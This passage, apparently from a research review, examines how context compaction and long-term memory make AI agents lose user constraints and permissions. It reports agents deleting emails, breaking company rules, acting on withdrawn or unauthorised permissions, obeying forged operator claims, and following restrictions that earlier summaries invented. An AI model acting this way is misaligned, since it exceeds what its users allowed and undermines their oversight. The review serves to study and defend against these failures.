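length(H) ≥ α · L
```

Coding agents usually wait until the window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

The next step is to select what stays. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) distinguishes selection by structure from selection by content. A rule such as "keep the last 10 messages" selects by structure, and in the invoice channel it could keep "Sam says it's fine" while deleting both of Dana's messages. In selection by content, a model judges what will matter later. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed request for a summary. Claude Code first tries measures that need less computation, such as shortening long tool outputs.

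The model then writes the summary. In Pi, an open-source coding harness, the summary has set sections for the task's goal, what the user wants or forbids, the work done so far, the main decisions and what to do next. The summarizer doesn't receive the agent's earlier reasoning, so a decision that appears only there can be lost. In the session that Woolford and Suzuki studied, an agent had worked out how to do exactly what the user wanted. After compaction, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from the same point without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs.

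Finally, the harness puts the summary into the model's input with a note explaining what it is. If the input doesn't indicate that details are missing, the model has little reason to search for them. Pi's note includes only a statement that the earlier history was compacted. Claude Code's also includes the location of the full transcript and a warning that the summary may be out of date.

The next compaction works on a history that already contains this summary. A harness could instead summarize the full transcript again for every question, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that this would cost $13 per question at Claude Fable 5's prices, given 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary. They also calculate that writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes.

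### Writing a summary before the question is known

A summarizer has to decide what to keep before anyone asks the next question. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a problem in communication. Alice has the whole history and may send Bob one short message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. Their main theorem equates two quantities:

```
shortest summary that keeps the error rate at or below ε
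    = shortest message with which Alice and Bob can do the same
```

The theorem covers a single compaction. It assumes that the question doesn't depend on what the summary contains, and that the model can't consult anything else, such as files or the old transcript. It also concerns only the amount of information, so it doesn't guarantee that a real summarizer could find the best summary.

A short enough summary must lose some information. Suppose the channel has dealt with 1,000 invoices, each either approved or not. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different summaries shorter than 1,000 bits, so if every summary is that short, at least two situations must share one. Those situations differ on at least one invoice. A model that has only the summary will give the same answer about that invoice in both situations, and will be wrong in one of them.

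However, 1,000 bits is only about 125 typed characters. A summary several pages long has ample room for the status of every invoice, and certainly for one withdrawal. Space becomes the limiting factor only when the summary must answer every question someone might ask about a long history, including who said what and when. In practice, the summary is written before the questions are known, so it can leave out a short, important fact while keeping pages of progress notes.

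A summary can be poor even when the summariser is told what kind of question will follow. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. The answers afterward were little better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing set membership, made far fewer errors in the same space, though it is not yet known whether a language model could reliably use one placed in its input.

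### How many instructions survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied what they call side constraints: instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force until the user changes them. (This is a different team from the one that studied role separation.) Their first experiment was based on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a user message told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

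The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Repeating the instruction right after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because the summary had already changed "suggest deletions" to "delete".

Their larger test, ConPact, inserts one constraint into each of 150 long histories, using 15 different constraints in turn. The histories cover chat, tool use and research, and most are about 100,000 tokens long. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. For GPT-5.4-mini, which had longer histories, the share kept ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. Constraints usually survived more often when they were near the end of the history or when the history was short, with up to about 90% surviving at 10,000 tokens.

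The 17% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work. The researchers made the chat and tool-use histories long enough by joining separate conversations on similar topics, about 128 for a typical chat history, and they normally put the constraint at the start. A summarizer might reasonably treat an instruction from 127 conversations ago as obsolete. But even in histories that weren't joined, the best method kept only 28.6% of 126 constraints from real software issues.

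Salle and colleagues found a much higher survival rate in real coding sessions between people and agents. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction, used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand, and used another model to check the next summary for each one. About 81% survived, or 75.5% when the judge came from a different model family. The sessions were coherent ones in Claude Code, and each constraint was checked after a single compaction, which may explain much of the difference from ConPact.

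The average hides a large difference between types of constraint:

| Type of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | "Add a button that exports invoices." | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | "Run the tests before every change." | 35.9% |
| Exclusion | "Don't touch the payment code." | 36.8% |

(The examples are invented.)

Losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Losses varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

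### Why a lost prohibition is harder to recover

Suppose a summary omits both the user's request for an export button and the instruction to leave the payment code alone. When the agent opens the project, it may find a half-finished button, a test for it and a note in the task list, and can work out from these what to build. But the untouched payment code looks the same whether or not the user has forbidden changes to it, so the agent can learn of the prohibition only from the user's words.

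Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks compaction-friendly because they typically have a fixed goal and let the agent save its work in files, where it can reread much of what it has lost. In their own experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came early or late, so a developer who looked only at the scores would miss that the summaries were losing rules.

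This explains why losing a prohibition does more damage, but not why summaries drop prohibitions more often, since the judge looked only at the summaries. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizer concentrates on what the agent needs in order to continue. An agent can continue without knowing what it mustn't do, though it can't be sure of continuing correctly.

They also report that agents that broke the rules against copying began doing so before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why the copying started.

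### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

Chen (2026) tested the effect on actions directly in *Governance Decay*. Each run began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Seven models each attempted nine such tasks three times, giving 189 runs for each row of this table.

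| What the model received | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary of the history | 30% |
| Summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |
| Full history, in which nobody had stated the rule | 47% |

After compaction, individual models broke the rule in 0% to 59% of runs. In the 81 runs where judges checked the summary, agents never broke the rule if the summary still contained it, but did so 40% of the time if it was missing. A further test on GLM-5.1 gives stronger evidence that the omission was the cause. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary.

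The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of runs with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large.

Compaction mostly increased violations of rules that a model couldn't have learned in training. Violations of company policies, such as spending limits, rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. Models tend to refuse requests that would break those norms even if nobody has told them to. "Only Dana may approve payments" is a company policy, so a model couldn't recover it from its training if a summary left it out.

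Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, which raises the violation rates. Agents broke the rules in 7% of runs when summaries were limited to 300 words and in 28% when the limit was 15 words. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message.

### Pinning a rule, and unpinning it

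With pinning, the remedy in the table's third row, the harness keeps the rule outside the part of the history that it compacts and reinserts the exact wording after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

Wang and colleagues used a small separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify the rules worth pinning. It reads each user message and adds any constraint to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list contained between 90% and 95% of the constraints, while the summaries alone had kept between 1% and 12%. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54%, barely above chance, to between 93% and 96%.

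This is strong evidence for keeping rules separate from the account of the work, but the test didn't include withdrawn constraints. An assistant needs a way to remove rules from the list as well as add them. The earlier study of outdated reminders found that models often follow an old rule if a list still contains it, and they could likewise act on a pinned permission that Dana has since withdrawn.

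A list built from user messages also needs to record who wrote each one. Sam Lee's messages have the user tag too, so his "Always pay within five days" could be pinned beside Dana's rules. Chen found that when a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, agents broke the rules in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced this to 10%. The model can't verify a claim of authority from text alone, so Chen recommends that real changes come through a separate, trusted channel.

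### "Payment approved"

The fifth prediction was that once a statement is separated from its source, its authority cannot be recovered. Suppose the assistant has only the summary line "Invoice 114: payment approved." At least three different histories could have produced that line.

| What happened in the channel | Should the assistant pay? |
|---|---|
| Dana approved the invoice | Yes |
| Dana approved it, then withdrew her approval | No |
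| Sam Lee wrote that the payment had been approved | No |

A colleague writes, "Sam says it's fine, go ahead." Based on this summary alone, always paying would be wrong in two of the three cases and always refusing would be wrong in the third. To be right every time, the assistant would have to ask Dana or read the original messages.

Adding a source repairs only part of the problem. "Payment approved by Dana" rules out the third history but not the second. A pinned rule that only Dana may approve payments would help the assistant notice that the original line names no approver, but it would find nothing wrong with the line that names Dana. The record also needs the later event:

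```
Invoice 114: not approved.
Dana approved it, then withdrew her approval.
Only Dana can approve it again.
```

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for this kind of error in summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves. Each task had a hidden record of what the agent was allowed to do. On one new set of tasks, 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's contained false claims of permission. These are minimum figures, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a program had flagged.

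Across several test sets, the readers confirmed 42 such summaries. In 18, someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it, as in the table's second row. In 21 others, someone without the authority to approve anything had made a remark such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", which is close to the third row.

Chu then restarted the agent from the moment of compaction with different versions of the summary. With the summaries as written, agents took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs. When neutral filler replaced the false sentences, the number fell to 7, and with the full history it was zero. In later runs, the drop was smaller, from 17 of 48 to 11, and there were 4 unauthorized actions even with the full history. Chu also tested two larger open models, and none of their 12 false permissions led to an unauthorized action. But 11 of the 12 came from one task on which gpt-oss-20b had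 also rarely taken unauthorized actions, so it is unclear whether larger models are safer.

Summaries can also add restrictions that nobody stated. Chu found these in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. Chu notes that OpenAI has reported a case from its own training runs in which a model obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had made up in a summary. Chu's original instructions vaguely required approval for some actions. When Chu changed them to require approval only for actions named in the rules or the request, the rate of invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

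### When a memory outlives its limits

Compaction serves a single piece of work, but a long-term memory lasts across many, so a claim may come up again months later, when nobody remembers where it came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it authority collapse when a memory keeps a claim, even a true one, but loses the limits that its source put on its use. For example, an assistant may update a user's profile if the user says they live in Seattle, but shouldn't if the claim comes from a third-party report. Either statement can be stored as "The user lives in Seattle."

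Zhan and colleagues' benchmark has 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but in one the user states the claim, while in the other it comes from a tool or the assistant and the user never adopts it. They combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. Authority collapsed in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one avoided this only because it never stored the unauthorized claims.

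Across all combinations, the systems stored 26.0% of the unauthorized claims. About two-thirds of those stored claims (17.8% of all the unauthorized claims) lost their limits and implied too much authority.

The researchers then gave models ready-made memories and measured how often the models took the action the claim seemed to support. The label in the table is a separate field that states what the memory may be used for.

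| Memory | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim only, with authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in words and authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The results in the first row were bound to be nearly equal because the model receives the same text in both cases, so they illustrate the fifth prediction more than they test it. The second row is more surprising because models often ignored a source stated in plain words in the memory, while a label had a much stronger effect.

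Labels also worked when a model assigned them. In a complete system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Qwen3.7-Max choosing the labels, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%. The success rate on authorized tasks was 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them. Both rates were low because the system often hadn't stored the necessary claim.

These labels would fail in the invoice channel, though. The system derives them from role tags, so it treats everything a user says as authorized and would give "payment approved" the same label whether it came from Lee or Dana. In a group, the labels need to depend on the person and the kind of decision. The group memory tests described earlier don't measure this either.

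### Keeping permissions up to date

A label that was right when the system stored it can also become wrong later. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests memories of permissions that people grant, narrow and withdraw. In one example, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. An approver later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory wrongly takes this as a wider permission, and the agent then orders refreshments.

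Seven models wrote memories, and two others acted on them. The model writing a memory either read the whole history at once or updated its previous memory as each new part arrived. The table gives averages across purchasing, cybersecurity and finance.

| How the model wrote the memory | Carried out forbidden requests | Carried out permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
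| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in steps | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, updated in steps but rebuilt from the history every third time | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Structured records did worst when the model updated them in steps, so a tidy format doesn't guarantee accuracy. Sometimes the model mistook a remark for a new permission. In other cases, mainly in cybersecurity, it tried to record a real change but produced an invalid update, so the system kept the old permission. Dana's withdrawal could go unrecorded in the same way.

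In experiments by Cerruti and colleagues, agents acted on a false permission in their memory in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the record and changed nothing else, this happened in one of 390 trials. The agents were already following their memory faithfully, so training them to be more obedient wouldn't have helped.

When the system filtered its records by source, keeping a permission only if every source cited for it had the authority to grant it, forbidden actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but permitted ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter removed valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague without that authority.

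Rebuilding the memory from the original history worked much better, but required up to three times as much reading. The fifth prediction therefore holds for a summary or memory on its own, but not for a system that keeps the messages and rereads them. In one purchasing test, agents carried out 2.5% of forbidden requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading remarks, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The safest time to reread Dana's messages is just before a payment is sent.
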